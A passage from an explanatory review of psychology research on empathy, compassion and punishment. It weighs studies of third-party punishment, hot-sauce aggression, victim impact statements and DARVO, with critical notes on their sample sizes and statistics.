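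The effect seemed to depend on whether participants had been bullied themselves. Among those who had seen the harsh ratings, the 18 who had been bullied gave the judge much louder blasts than they gave the victim (a difference of 0.83 standard deviations), while the 13 who had not been bullied showed no reliable difference. These groups are tiny, but Smith's account would predict this pattern, since someone who has been rejected should find it easier to imagine the victim's resentment.

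PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014) describes research at New York University in which people were more likely to punish a non-violent offense as third parties than as victims. So the manager might want a penalty that the friend wouldn't have asked for. This finding fits Smith less well, because if onlookers share only a fainter version of the victim's resentment, they should punish less than victims do.

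### When punishing costs money

*The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2015) used games in which punishing or helping cost participants money, unlike moving a slider. The games were much like the one with Mark and Rick, with live players and real payments. One player had 100 points, worth $10, and could give any number of them to a second player, who had none, while an observer with 50 points watched. In one game, the observer could spend points only on punishment, and each point took two away from the first player. In the other, which had different participants, the observer could spend points only on help, and each point gave the second player two. Observers also completed a questionnaire about how much concern they generally feel for people who are worse off than they are.

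In each game, the main analysis included 89 observers who had seen an unfair split, in which the second player got a quarter of the points or less. Observers who were more compassionate by nature gave more in the helping game (a correlation of 0.24). In the punishment game, the correlation between compassion and punishment was 0.00. With 89 observers, this result can't rule out a true correlation of around 0.2, but a correlation near the 0.6 or 0.7 that Camara and colleagues found is very unlikely.

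Only 37 of the 89 observers in the punishment game punished anyone. Among those 37, the more compassionate people punished less, but the correlation of −0.30 was not significant. It became stronger and significant when Weng and colleagues adjusted for mood, income, the wish to look good and several other factors. This result shouldn't be relied on heavily, because the pattern came mostly from 21 people who had themselves been stingy when they played the first role. The helping result isn't very secure either. Weng and colleagues excluded two people who had given away everything they had, and with them included, compassion no longer significantly predicted helping after the same kind of adjustment.

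In an earlier study by the same group, observers could take money from the first player and give it to the second. More compassionate people did more of this, and compassion was linked to it about as strongly as to pure helping. Compassionate observers were thus willing to make the unfair player poorer when the money went to the victim. This is consistent with wanting to protect or repay the victim without particularly wanting the other player to suffer.

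Other studies mostly agree that compassion is more closely tied to helping than to punishing. In a 2012 experiment by Leliveld and colleagues, summarized by Liu and colleagues, people high in empathy were inclined to compensate victims, while people low in empathy more often preferred to punish perpetrators. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* reports only a fragile relation between trait compassion and punishing the offender. The correlation was at most 0.15, and reached that only when the first player had given nothing.

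At least one study is an exception. According to Camara and colleagues, a 2018 study by Lu and McKeown found that people higher in empathic concern were more willing to punish unfair members of another group than to compensate members of their own. Hostility between groups may have contributed to that result.

Personality scores can't show what would happen if people became more compassionate, so one approach is to study people who have spent years trying to. McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims*, recruited meditators with an average of 40,000 hours of practice. The meditators punished less than non-meditators when they themselves had been treated unfairly. When they watched someone else receive an unfair split, as Weng and colleagues point out, they punished about as much as non-meditators but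 gave more to the victim. People who meditate this much are unusual in other ways too, so the practice may not have made them more generous.

Weng and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 56 adults to practice either compassion meditation or reappraisal, a technique of rethinking upsetting events to feel less upset by them. Both groups practiced for 30 minutes a day for two weeks. They then played the games, which the experimenters presented as a separate study. The analysis included only participants who believed the other players were real, 30 in the helping game and 41 in the punishment game.

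The compassion group spent an average of $1.14 on helping the victim and the reappraisal group spent $0.61, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they punished. Untrained people in the earlier games had helped about as much as the compassion group and more than the reappraisal group, so reappraisal seems to have lowered helping, while two weeks of compassion training seems to have had little effect on it. If the training didn't change helping, its failure to change punishment is weak evidence that compassion doesn't make people more punitive. A sample of 41 could also have missed anything but a large difference.

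### Why do the results conflict?

The studies that found a strong link between concern and punishment differ in several ways at once from those that found none.

| What observers saw | Concern | Cost of punishing | Link between concern and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately hurt in animations | Felt for these victims | None | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Terrorism, sexual assault, war | Felt for these victims | None | Positive |
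| A stranger judged unlikable | Felt for this victim | None | Not significant |
| An unfair split of $10 | General disposition | Own money | 0.00 |
| An unfair split of $10, after training | Two weeks of practice | Own money | No significant difference |

Compassionate people may punish only when they have no way to help, but having no way to help is evidently not enough to turn concern into punishment. Participants who watched the animations couldn't comfort the victims or pay for their treatment, so asking for a harsh penalty may have been their only way to express concern. Observers in Weng's punishment game couldn't help either, but the more compassionate ones kept their money rather than punishing more.

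Having the option to help the victim does affect how much people punish overall. In six experiments, van Doorn and colleagues found that people preferred compensating the victim, and that this preference hardly changed with the situation or the available options. What observers look at also seems to matter. In *Of facts and faces*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 324 participants, observers punished more when they saw the offender's face and compensated more when they saw the victim's. A poster on the same research, *Of Facts and Faces (2026)*, adds that facial expressions and written information about the people made no difference. If attending to a victim has the same effect outside the laboratory, a manager who keeps thinking about the friend might try harder to get the friend's bonus back than to punish the colleague.

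People can compensate victims out of anger as well as concern, though, and anger is not the only motive for punishment. *Why We Help The Wronged*, a dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, found that moral outrage motivated people to compensate victims of norm violations, whereas empathic concern motivated compensation in other situations. In *Intentions versus outcomes*, both anger at the person who divided the money and compassion for the person who received it influenced compensation. An angry observer may pay the victim to put right what the offender did.

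Cost is another possible explanation, since it may reduce punishment in general. People can demand ten years in prison for a terrorist without giving anything up, and more would presumably punish unfair players if it were free. But cost can't by itself explain why compassion among Weng's observers went with paying to help and not with paying to punish, because both cost exactly the same. Participants could also deliver noise blasts without giving anything up, and feeling sorry for the victim still didn't significantly predict how loud the blasts were.

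More direct evidence suggests that the seriousness of the wrong matters. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that compassion was linked to punishment when injustice was high but not when it was low. An unfair split of $10 is a mild wrong. The second player starts with nothing and can't end up with less, so an observer may see greed without seeing anyone suffer. Observers may punish more when the offender takes something the victim already had. Rotterdam School of Management describes a game in which one player could take chips from another. Observers could give up some of their own chips to punish the taker in one version and to compensate the victim in another, and they were more willing to punish. But the game doesn't show whether the observers who felt most for the victim were the ones who punished.

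Serious wrongs are often more clearly wrong. *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt* (Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert, 2022) reports six studies in which people did less to punish others at their own expense when it was unclear whether anyone had violated a norm. Terrorism clearly violates one, while someone who keeps most of a windfall might think the money was theirs to keep. Seriousness and clarity could each strengthen the link between compassion and punishment, so comparing large and small injustices may mix their effects.

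The most important difference may be between being a compassionate person and feeling compassion for a particular victim. Camara and colleagues asked participants how sorry they felt for the person who had just been hurt. Weng's questionnaire measured people's compassion in general, not their feelings about the player who got the bad split. A generally compassionate person may also feel for the offender. In the office example, a kind manager might feel sorry for the friend but also worry about what dismissal would do to the colleague. A manager who is fond of the friend but not especially kind has less reason to spare the colleague. A zero correlation between general compassion and punishment is therefore compatible with a strong effect of compassion for a particular victim.

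The same objection applies to the training. Participants practiced compassion for a loved one, themselves, a stranger and someone they were in conflict with. Weng and colleagues note that the last exercise is close to practicing compassion for a wrongdoer. It should make people gentler toward wrongdoers, and it could have canceled out any extra punishment on the victim's behalf.

In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another*, Condon and DeSteno (2010) staged a scene in which one person cheated to earn more than the others. Observers normally punished the cheater, but they did not when the experimenters had induced them to feel compassion for a separate person. This is one of the few studies here in which researchers changed compassion directly. But the cheater had not caused that person's suffering, so the participants had nobody to blame for it. Martin Hoffman's theory predicts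 sympathy without anger in that situation. If the participants had felt the same compassion for someone the cheater had robbed, they might have punished him more.

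## Does empathy lead people to harm someone who has done nothing wrong?

A manager who punishes the colleague for stealing credit is at least reacting to something the colleague did. If the colleague had instead written his own proposal and were only competing with the friend for the same bonus, would feeling sorry for her make an observer willing to hurt him?

Buffone and Poulin argue that empathy could lead people to harm someone who has done nothing wrong. They ran two studies, one about conflicts participants remembered and the other about giving hot sauce to an innocent competitor. The psychologist Paul Bloom publicized the work as evidence that caring for one person can lead to baseless aggression toward another, and Farsides wrote his critique partly in response.

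### Conflicts that people remembered

In the first study, 69 psychology students recalled a serious conflict from the past year between someone they cared about and another person. They rated how emotionally harmful it had been for the person they cared about, and how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they had felt at the time. To measure aggression, Buffone and Poulin counted the ways each student had confronted the other person, whether physically, verbally, or by some other means such as the justice system.

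The researchers had predicted that empathy would go with more aggression when the loved one was distressed. Farsides checked the article's online appendix and found that the results didn't quite match this prediction. The clearest result was that when the conflict had done little emotional harm, students who felt more empathy had confronted the other person in fewer ways (a standardized slope of −0.54). When it had done a lot of harm, they had confronted the other person in somewhat more ways, but that slope, 0.28, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). PsyPost's *Exploring the connection between empathy, neurohormones and aggression* (2014), a summary written by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, nonetheless reports that empathy made students more likely to act aggressively when the loved one was distressed.

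Farsides is right that this doesn't confirm the prediction, but it doesn't refute it. A real slope of 0.28 could easily fail to reach significance with only 69 people. The relationship between empathy and confrontation also varied with how much harm the conflict had done, which is part of what Buffone and Poulin expected.

The measure of aggression is a bigger problem. Of the 69 students, 43 hadn't confronted anyone, 21 had done so in one way, five in two ways and nobody in three. Counting the ways someone was aggressive also reveals little about how much harm they did. In an example from Farsides, a woman who once held back her husband's arm and told him to stop scaring their son would score two, while a man who beat his wife every day for a month would score one.

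Farsides also points out that students rated how compassionate they had felt during the conflict without saying toward whom. Some may have felt compassion for both sides. That could explain why the more empathic students confronted people less when the harm was slight, and it would fit Adam Smith's idea that sympathy for the target restrains resentment.

Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't show whether empathy leads people to harm the innocent, because many of the people the students confronted had presumably done something wrong.

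### The letter and the hot sauce

In the second study, which had 162 participants, the target had done nothing wrong. Each participant read a letter supposedly from another student, who had just bought a new car and had never been so short of money. In one version, the writer wasn't bothered and expected things to improve soon. In the other, the writer was scared of having to pay for something unexpected. Half the readers of each version tried to imagine how the writer felt, and half tried to focus on the facts.

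Participants then learned that the writer would compete against another student in a math contest for $20. They chose how much hot sauce this competitor would get, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (three teaspoons), with each point adding half a teaspoon. The averages were as follows, with teaspoons in parentheses.

| The writer of the letter | Readers who imagined the writer's feelings | Readers who stayed objective | Difference |
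|---|---|---|---|
| Scared about money | 4.70 (1.85) | 3.57 (1.29) | +1.13 (+0.57) |
| Not bothered | 3.91 (1.46) | 4.64 (1.82) | −0.73 (−0.37) |
| Average, if the groups were equal in size | 4.31 (1.65) | 4.11 (1.55) | +0.20 (+0.10) |

Imagining a scared student's feelings raised the competitor's dose by a little over half a teaspoon, while imagining an untroubled student's feelings lowered it by more than a third of a teaspoon. Averaged over both letters, imagining added only a tenth of a teaspoon. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that empathizing with someone generally makes people harsher to that person's rivals. Buffone and Poulin claim only that it does so when the person is distressed.

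Even that claim looks less secure when different groups are compared. People who imagined a scared student's feelings gave about the same amount of sauce as people who read objectively about a student with no worries (4.70 and 4.64). Farsides notes that the result depends at least as much on how little sauce people gave after reading the scared student's letter objectively as on how much they gave after imagining the student's feelings.

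The objective readers' results are hard to explain. Both letters described a student with a new car and very little money, and differed mainly in how the student felt about it. Readers told to be objective gave 1.07 points less when the writer was scared, a larger change than among readers who imagined the writer's feelings, who gave 0.79 more. An observer who wants to protect a needy student has no reason to go easier on the competitor when the student is scared. Perhaps people who have just been told to be objective overcorrect when a letter is emotional.

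It might also be chance. The groups had about 40 people each. If doses within a group had a standard deviation of two points, a reasonable guess for a seven-point scale, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The rise of 1.13 would be larger than that, but the fall of 0.73 would not.

### Do the criticisms hold up?

Participants knew the sauce was meant to cause pain, so they may have given some just to cooperate, as Farsides argues. This probably explains why every group gave more than a teaspoon, but not why the groups gave different amounts, since all had the same information about the sauce. It does make the harm less striking, because participants were choosing from a range the experimenters had approved.

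Participants could also have given extra sauce out of protectiveness, to help the writer win, and the researchers more or less agree. Anneke Buffone told PsyPost that participants had learned the sauce would hinder performance, so a larger dose presumably improved the writer's chances. In University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), Michael Poulin describes people harming someone who is "in the way" of a person they care about, and compares them to parents who do something destructive to their child's competitor.

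The experiment can't show whether participants also wanted the competitor to suffer, because hurting the competitor was the only way to help the writer. An experimenter could find out by telling some participants that the writer would get the $20 whatever happened in the contest. People who only wanted to help should then give no extra sauce. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes a precedent for this kind of test, in which Mark Sibicky and colleagues studied help that brought a short-term benefit but could do long-term harm. Participants who felt empathic concern gave less help when they knew about the possible harm, as we would expect if they cared about the person's welfare and not just about doing something.

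Buffone and Poulin also wanted to rule out anger. According to PsyPost, they ruled out trait aggression and impulsiveness as explanations. Ruling out these traits adds little in the second study, because random assignment already spreads aggressive and impulsive people roughly evenly across the groups. It also doesn't show whether participants got angry at the competitor during the study.

Farsides's objection about the missing manipulation check is more serious. He found no report that the instructions had changed how much participants felt for the writer. They probably did, since instructions like these usually do, but the wording was odd. Participants told to imagine the writer's feelings were also told not to attend to all the information, because it would distract them from recalling what was relevant. Some may have thought they were taking a memory test. Without ratings of concern,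 the experiment shows how the instructions affected the dose, but empathy's role is inferred.

The experiment also had no group that read the letter without instructions. Farsides uses the two groups who read about the untroubled student as a makeshift baseline, although they had received instructions too. Their averages ranged from 3.91 to 4.64, so the supposedly aggressive group, at 4.70, was barely above that range. McAuliffe and colleagues found that uninstructed people feel about as much concern as people who try to empathize, which suggests that the objective group was the unusual one. If so, the experiment may show that detachment reduces the harm people do to an innocent rival of someone in distress. Empathy would still contribute to the harm, but it would be the empathy people ordinarily feel without prompting.

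Farsides concludes that Buffone and Poulin's article contains no good evidence that empathy fosters baseless aggression. That seems right about the first study but slightly too harsh about the second, where random assignment produced a sizable difference in the condition where Buffone and Poulin expected one. Still, this is a single result, and the pattern around it is strange. There seems to be no published reply to Farsides and no direct replication, although other researchers have often cited Buffone and Poulin's article. PsyPost's summary suggests that empathy could lead someone to blame an innocent person for a crime to protect a friend, but neither study tested anything like that.

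### The hormone genes

Buffone and Poulin also used saliva samples to examine participants' genes. The University at Buffalo press release mistakenly describes the samples as a way to measure hormone levels. Oxytocin and vasopressin are hormones that also carry signals in the brain, and they work by attaching to receptors on cells. People inherit slightly different versions of the genes for these receptors. Each of a person's two copies of the oxytocin receptor gene, for example, has either an A or a G at a point called rs53576. A stretch called RS3 in the vasopressin receptor gene is longer in some people than in others.

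Animal studies had linked vasopressin to aggression in defense of a mate or offspring, so Buffone and Poulin suspected that empathy leads to aggression through the same biological system that makes people care for others. Poulin adds that oxytocin and vasopressin both seem to make people approach one another, whether to comfort or to attack. This explanation is hard to disprove, because either behavior would support it.

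In both studies, according to PsyPost, people with two short copies of the vasopressin variant were less aggressive than people with a long version. In one study, people with two Gs at the oxytocin variant rs53576 were more aggressive than everyone else. A third variant, RS1, made no difference. The vasopressin result is a little more credible because it appeared in both studies, whereas the oxytocin result differed between them. The oxytocin variant mattered in combination with empathy and the threat to the loved one in the first study, but in combination with empathy alone in the second.

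These studies were much too small to answer such questions. Suppose again that doses have a standard deviation of two points and the 162 participants divide evenly into groups.

| Question | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Does imagining the writer's feelings change the dose? | 0.6 points |
| Does that effect depend on the writer's distress? | 1.2 points |
| Does that dependence differ between people with different genes? | 2.5 points |

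The margin of error doubles at each step because the researcher is comparing differences based on fewer people. By the last question, the margin covers a large part of a scale that runs only from 1 to 7. Answering that question as precisely as the first would take 16 times as many participants, or about 2,600. Genetic groups are also rarely equal in size, which widens the margin further. In the first study, only 16 people carried an A at rs53576.

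With samples like these, a real effect has to be very large to reach significance, and estimates that reach it are usually too large. Researchers who examine several variants also have several chances to find an effect. Three variants, each tested with and without the victim's distress, make six tests. If the tests are independent and none of the variants has an effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result is more than one in four.

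Studies of other samples have linked anger and aggression to different variants. Moons, Way and Taylor (2014), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin receptor polymorphisms interact with circulating neuropeptides to predict human emotional reactions to stress*, studied 166 people and linked anger to RS1, the variant that made no difference to Buffone and Poulin's participants, but only in men who had high vasopressin levels after a stressful experience. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2024 review, describes studies that tied aggression in adolescents to two other points in the oxytocin receptor gene. *Association between the Oxytocin Receptor Gene (OXTR) and Childhood Aggression*, a 2017 conference abstract, reports that aggression is highly heritable but that few individual variants have shown reliable associations with it.

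Studies of oxytocin itself have also had mixed results. *Aggression in Women*, a 2018 review, describes research in which giving women oxytocin lowered their aggression, but only if they were feeling anxious. In another study, breastfeeding women, who typically have high oxytocin levels, were more aggressive than other women. So the genetic results add very little to the case that empathy causes aggression. The case doesn't depend on them, though, because empathy could make people hurt a competitor whatever their version of rs53576.

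### Moving one child up the waiting list

People can also lose out because of someone's empathy without being attacked. In 1995, Batson and colleagues published two experiments on this. In the first, participants acted as supervisors who assigned workers to tasks, and the experimenters led some participants to feel empathy for one worker. In the second, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child on a waiting list for help. They could leave her where she was or move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more.

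In both experiments, participants tended to act fairly if the experimenters had not led them to feel empathy. Those who felt empathy for someone were significantly more likely to favor that person. They don't seem to have persuaded themselves that this was right. In the first experiment, participants who favored someone agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral.

Participants showed partiality toward Sheri, but there is no sign that they wished the other children harm. Batson treats altruism and the wish to uphold justice as separate motives. Feeling for Sheri gives someone a reason to help her, but no reason to want other children to wait. If the charity had found enough money to help every child at once, a participant who had moved Sheri up would presumably have been pleased.

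The hot sauce experiment is a harder case. The participant's plan for helping the writer works only if the sauce hurts the competitor or slows them down. Sheri, by contrast, gets her treatment early whether or not her place on the list harms anyone else. The other children lose out because there isn't enough help for everyone.

Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, report that altruism toward one person can threaten the good of a whole group, sometimes more powerfully than selfishness does. Both motives can lead someone to take too much for one person, whether for themselves or for the person they feel empathy for.

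Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, found a similar effect in children. The study randomly assigned 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 to have empathic concern for a particular character induced or not. The children then played games in which they and others divided resources. Those who felt concern shared much more with that character and were more willing to accept offers that left them worse off. Wang concludes that concern took priority over fairness. But these children were giving up their own share, which most people would call generous, whereas the participants who moved Sheri up did so at other children's expense.

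The children in the empathy condition also more often rejected offers that favored them. In the usual version of this game, a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing, so rejecting it would have helped nobody. They may have disliked being better off than the other player, which is a concern about fairness.

Learning about a particular person may not always have this effect. In three experiments on who should get scarce vaccines and similar dilemmas, *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* reports that identifying a single person had no effect or made participants less willing to help that person in two of them. These experiments changed how much participants knew about the person, while Batson and colleagues set out to change how participants felt, so the results don't contradict each other. But the three experiments suggest that a name and a few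 details may not be enough to produce favoritism.

### Does the difference matter to the people who lose?

It would be wrong to treat partiality as the harmless version of empathy's dark side, because the observer's motive matters little to the people harmed. A child who waits longer for treatment waits just as long whether the person responsible disliked that child or never thought about them. Similarly, the competitor's mouth burns just as much if the participant was only trying to help a student in need. The stakes are also far higher on a hospital waiting list than in a hot sauce experiment.

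But the motive affects how far the harm goes and what would prevent it. Someone who only wants to help Sheri has no reason to harm the other children further once she has her place, while someone who wants them to suffer might keep going.

Rules might also work better against partiality than against hostility. The participants who favored one worker already thought that favoring her was unfair, so a rule against it would only require them to do what they believed was right. Observers who are angry at an accused person usually believe that he deserves to be punished, and reminding them to be fair could make them more determined to punish him.

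Another possibility is to hide patients' identities. In three studies, Ritov and Garcia (2022) asked participants to imagine being hospital officials with too few ventilators during the pandemic. Participants were less willing to take a ventilator from an older patient and give it to a younger one when they knew the patients' names. Ritov and Garcia argue that anonymity could therefore help officials save more years of life. Not everyone would agree that younger patients should come first, so it is debatable whether participants who knew the names decided badly.

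Their result also complicates the obvious remedy for the waiting list, which is to introduce participants to the other children too. This might make participants fairer to everyone, but it might also make them reluctant to move any child up, even when one further down the list has a much better claim.

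## What changes when the observer hears only the victim's account?

In the office example, the listener has heard the friend's story but not the colleague's. The colleague might have an explanation, an apology or a different memory of who wrote the proposal. Studies of mock jurors and other observers suggest that people often side with a victim before either party has said much, and that they become less punitive when they hear from a remorseful wrongdoer. It is less clear that hearing both sides makes people more accurate, because most of these studies measured the harshness of people's judgments rather than their accuracy.

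### Seeing one person as the doer and the other as the sufferer

Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, argued that people see two roles in a moral event, an agent who does good or harm and a patient who receives it. Once people put someone in one role, they struggle to see that person in the other. Victims therefore seem less capable of wrongdoing, and wrongdoers seem less easily hurt. If this is right, a listener who sees the friend as the victim may overlook anything she did to the colleague.

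One of their experiments resembles the office dispute. The 101 participants read about Jeffrey and Michael, who wanted the same promotion. Jeffrey hid a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk and got him fired. Participants then read that each man had short-changed a waitress, and rated which of them deserved more blame for it, on a seven-point scale with "can't decide" in the middle. On average, they blamed Jeffrey more, but their answers were only about a quarter of a point from the middle. (The published averages fit this result only if the scale ran in the opposite direction from the one that the article describes, which is probably a slip.)

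Even this small difference may not be due to Michael's being a victim. Framing a rival makes Jeffrey seem more likely to cheat a waitress on purpose, so participants may have blamed him more without blaming Michael any less. The experiment did not include a third man, who had neither wronged anyone nor been wronged, for comparison.

Later evidence for typecasting is mixed. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large 2018 project replicated one result, that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. But hardly anyone would expect otherwise, even if they rejected the theory. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people attributed less agency to those who did harm than to those who did good or neither. Typecasting predicts instead that wrongdoers will seem especially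 agentic. Xiao, in a plan for a further replication, noted that the original studies had too few participants. Typecasting is therefore a plausible reason for one-sided judgment, but better evidence comes from studies that varied whose account people heard.

### Victim statements in real courts

In a victim impact statement, a victim tells the court before sentencing how the crime affected their life. Some legal scholars worry that these statements lead to harsher sentences by making people feel for the victim. US states began giving victims a right to be heard in 1982, and all 50 allowed victim impact evidence by 2000. Because states changed their laws in different years, researchers can check whether sentences changed when the law did.

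In *Balancing Emotional Scales*, Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki (2026) did this with 918,152 prison sentences for robbery, rape and assault in 21 states between 1983 and 2009. After adjusting for the year, the defendant's criminal record, and characteristics such as age and race, they found no significant change in sentence length for any of the three crimes. The data favored a statistical model without the change in the law over one with it by about 76 to 1 for robbery, 88 to 1 for rape and 250 to 1 for assault.

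However, the records show only that the law allowed victims to make a statement, not whether anyone made one. If one victim in ten did so, and each statement lengthened the sentence by a tenth, the average sentence would rise by only 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from other changes in sentencing. The records also cover only people who went to prison, so they can't show whether statements made judges more likely to imprison someone.

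If the statements really had no effect, at least two explanations are possible. Judges may have set their feelings aside, or they may already have felt for the victims, so a statement would have added little. Kahhale and colleagues favored the second explanation and ran two experiments to test it.

### Mock jurors who heard one side, both or neither

Online participants read a fictional police report about a car burglary and assault. They knew that the defendant was guilty and only had to recommend a sentence. Some also read a statement from the victim, who had been terrified that the burglar had a weapon and felt anxious for weeks afterward whenever he approached his car. Others read one from the defendant, who explained himself and said he wished he hadn't done it. The rest read both statements or neither. The average recommended sentences, in years, were as follows.

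| What participants read | First experiment (183 people) | Second experiment (233 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Police report only | 4.18 | 4.53 |
| Report and victim's statement | 6.27 | 3.95 |
| Report and defendant's statement | 2.36 | 2.52 |
| Report and both statements | 3.22 | 2.96 |

On average, the defendant's statement reduced the sentence by about 2.4 years in the first experiment and 1.5 years in the second. The victim's statement added about 1.5 years in the first experiment and made almost no difference in the second, a preregistered replication.

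The defendant's statement also changed how participants saw him. They felt much more empathy for him after reading it, by nearly one standard deviation across the two experiments. In the first experiment, they rated how "evolved" he seemed on a picture of an ape turning by stages into a man. He scored 72% with the police report alone, 75% with the victim's statement, 85% with both statements, and 92% with only his own. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

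In the second experiment, participants who had read the offender's statement were also less outraged and thought him less likely to reoffend. They attributed the crime more to his circumstances and less to his personality. Camara and colleagues had found that people who pity a victim tend to think the attacker is mean, but their participants never heard the attacker's explanation.

Participants who read both statements felt about as much for the victim as those who read only the victim's statement. This fits Adam Smith's account, in which an observer can become less hostile to the accused without feeling less sorry for the victim.

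Kahhale and colleagues conclude that people have an "empathic default". They already feel for the victim when they know only the facts of a crime, so the victim's statement adds little. They don't imagine the defendant's point of view until someone presents it to them. This fits the finding by McAuliffe and colleagues that people don't need to be told to feel for someone who is suffering.

### How strong is the case for an empathic default?

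The conclusion depends on the victim's statement having little or no effect, which the experiments don't establish. In the first experiment, the statement significantly lengthened the recommended prison sentences, although the difference between the police report alone and the report with the victim's statement was not significant by itself. One of the 49 people who read only the victim's statement recommended 40 years. Without that person, the group's average would fall from 6.27 years to about 5.6, still well above the 4.18-year average of those who read only the police report.

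Pooling the experiments doesn't settle whether the victim's statement has an effect. The combined effect was 0.15 standard deviations and not significant, but the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. The true effect could therefore be zero or nearly as large as that of the defendant's statement, which was 0.54 in the other direction.

Other mock-trial studies have also had conflicting results. Kahhale and colleagues cite several in which victim statements influenced sentences or made a death sentence more likely, and one in which they had no effect. They note that most research on these statements concerns death penalty cases. A statement about a murder may move jurors more than one about a car burglary, and deciding whether to impose a death sentence differs from choosing a number of years. Whom observers empathize with by default may also vary. Kahhale and colleagues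 note that some people feel little for victims of sexual assault, and that white mock jurors have reported more empathy for a white defendant than for a black one.

The experiments also leave unclear why the defendant's statement was so effective. He was sorry, and people often punish offenders less when they are sorry. Kahhale and colleagues compared the emotional words in the two statements and found no significant difference, but that comparison can't separate the effect of his remorse from the effect of hearing his side. A defiant statement might have lengthened his sentence. Because he was certainly guilty, the experiments also can't show what happens when an accused person denies the accusation.

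People can become more lenient even without an apology. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 female students imagined earning 100 tokens together with another student, who then kept about 90 of them. The other student came from a poor rural school in some rounds and a better-off city school in others. Participants' outrage at the split averaged 4.94 on a seven-point scale when the student was poor, compared with 6.30 when the student was better off. They also found full punishment less appropriate for the poor student, but still preferred some punishment. The response they rated highest was a partial punishment that removed half of the gap between the two players, which scored 4.17, compared with 3.44 when the student was better off.

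Even though these participants were the victims of the unfair split, they softened when they learned that the student responsible was poor. But that may be a good reason to soften. Participants rated the same split as slightly fairer when the other student was poor, and many people would agree that someone in need has a better claim to extra money.

It is also unclear whether the mock jurors who heard from the defendant judged him more fairly. They recommended shorter sentences, but nobody knows the right sentence for this crime. Hearing him may have corrected a bias against him, or an appealing statement may have distracted the jurors from what he did.

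### When both sides claim to be the victim

In a real dispute, the accused may claim to be the real victim. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, tested the effect of this claim in five experiments with 2,941 people. Participants read fictional news reports about an accusation, such as a sexual assault at a student party, which the accused student firmly denied. The report described the accuser as a victim of assault, the accused as a victim of false allegations, or neither as a victim. Participants then rated their empathy for each student and how believable, harmed and responsible each student was. Flusberg and colleagues combined these ratings into a support score from 0 to 6.

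| Accusation | Person described as a victim | Support for accuser | Support for accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman accuses man | Neither | 4.37 | 2.35 |
| Woman accuses man | Accuser | 4.37 | 2.18 |
| Woman accuses man | Accused | 4.08 | 2.77 |
| Man accuses woman | Neither | 3.75 | 2.90 |
| Man accuses woman | Accuser | 3.88 | 2.54 |
| Man accuses woman | Accused | 3.60 | 2.93 |

When a woman accused a man, calling her a victim did not increase the support she already had, as an empathic default would predict. Calling the man a victim raised support for him by about 0.4 points, and the increase was about the same whether he or a friend said it.

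The results differed when a man accused a woman. Readers gave him less support to begin with, and calling him a victim reduced support for the woman he accused. Calling her a victim had no reliable effect compared with calling neither of them a victim. Perhaps the word "victim" makes the most difference when readers don't already see the person as one. If so, whom readers see as the victim by default depends on who is accusing whom, and the listener might have been slower to side with a male friend.

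Flusberg and colleagues asked participants to copy the part of the report that had influenced them most. In these two experiments, between a third and a half of those who had read about a "victim" copied or mentioned such language, and the effects occurred mostly among them.

Some people accused of wrongdoing deny it, attack their accuser's credibility and claim to be the one who was harmed. Psychologists call this DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender". Harsey and Freyd (2020), in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, gave 316 students a story about violence between dating partners. An introduction stated that one partner had been violent and had left the other with a visible bruise. All the students read the victim's account. Half then read an account in which the violent partner used DARVO, and half read one in which that partner took responsibility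 and expressed remorse. Students rated both people from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Violent partner took responsibility | Violent partner used DARVO |
|---|---|---|
| Victim is believable | 2.42 | 2.01 |
| Victim is responsible | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Victim is abusive | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| Violent partner is believable | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Violent partner is responsible | 2.34 | 2.13 |
| Violent partner is abusive | 2.53 | 2.08 |

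DARVO made the violent partner seem less abusive and the victim seem more abusive, even though the students had just read what happened. It also reduced both people's credibility, but the violent partner's fell further.

The comparison exaggerates what DARVO adds to a simple denial, because the other violent partner confessed. A confession confirms the victim's story, so the victim would probably have seemed less believable after any denial. To measure the effect of the attack and the reversal, researchers would need a comparison group that read a simple denial.

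A later experiment is closer to the case of someone who has heard only one side. Harsey and Freyd (2023), in *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies*, had 230 students read a statement from Emily, who accused her professor of groping her. Some students then read that the professor had chosen not to comment, while others read an apology that admitted nothing, a DARVO statement, or both combined. Students whose statement included DARVO found the professor more believable and less abusive than the other students did, and found Emily less believable and more abusive. They were also less willing to punish him and more willing to punish her.

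Harsey and Freyd describe this as a perpetrator manipulating observers, but their students knew only that Emily had accused the professor. He said that he had never touched her, that she had flirted with him in the hope of a better grade, and that a false accusation might end his career. Either a guilty or an innocent professor might say all of this. Students who became less sure of his guilt after reading his response were not necessarily mistaken, since they had previously heard only one side.

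### Does warning observers help?

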